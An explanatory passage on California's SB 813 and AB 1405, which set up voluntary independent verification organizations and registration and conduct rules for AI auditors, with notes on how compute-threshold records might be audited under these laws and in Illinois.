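California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, provides for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI companies but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating these organizations. The agency must consider whether applicants manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also create procedures for suspending or removing organizations, with misrepresentations in audit reports and poor documentation among the factors considered. The organizations' annual reports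 to the state must cover their methods, funding and governance, but need not include their findings about particular companies. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must register with the state starting in 2029 and give the company they audit a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. They may not seek a job there during the audit, and the public can report misconduct. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own rules before national and international standards were ready.

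Both California laws define an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A comparison of compute records might qualify if it tested how a developer decides whether it has crossed the 10^26 threshold. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to their customers. They rate this moderately effective but relatively invasive. The US export-control agency doesn't yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

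A developer could voluntarily bring its compute records within the Illinois audit. The law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the auditor has to check that they do. If a developer committed in its framework to making verified disclosures of how it allocates compute, stating the threshold and unresolved remainder each time, the auditor would probably have to check whether it had done so.
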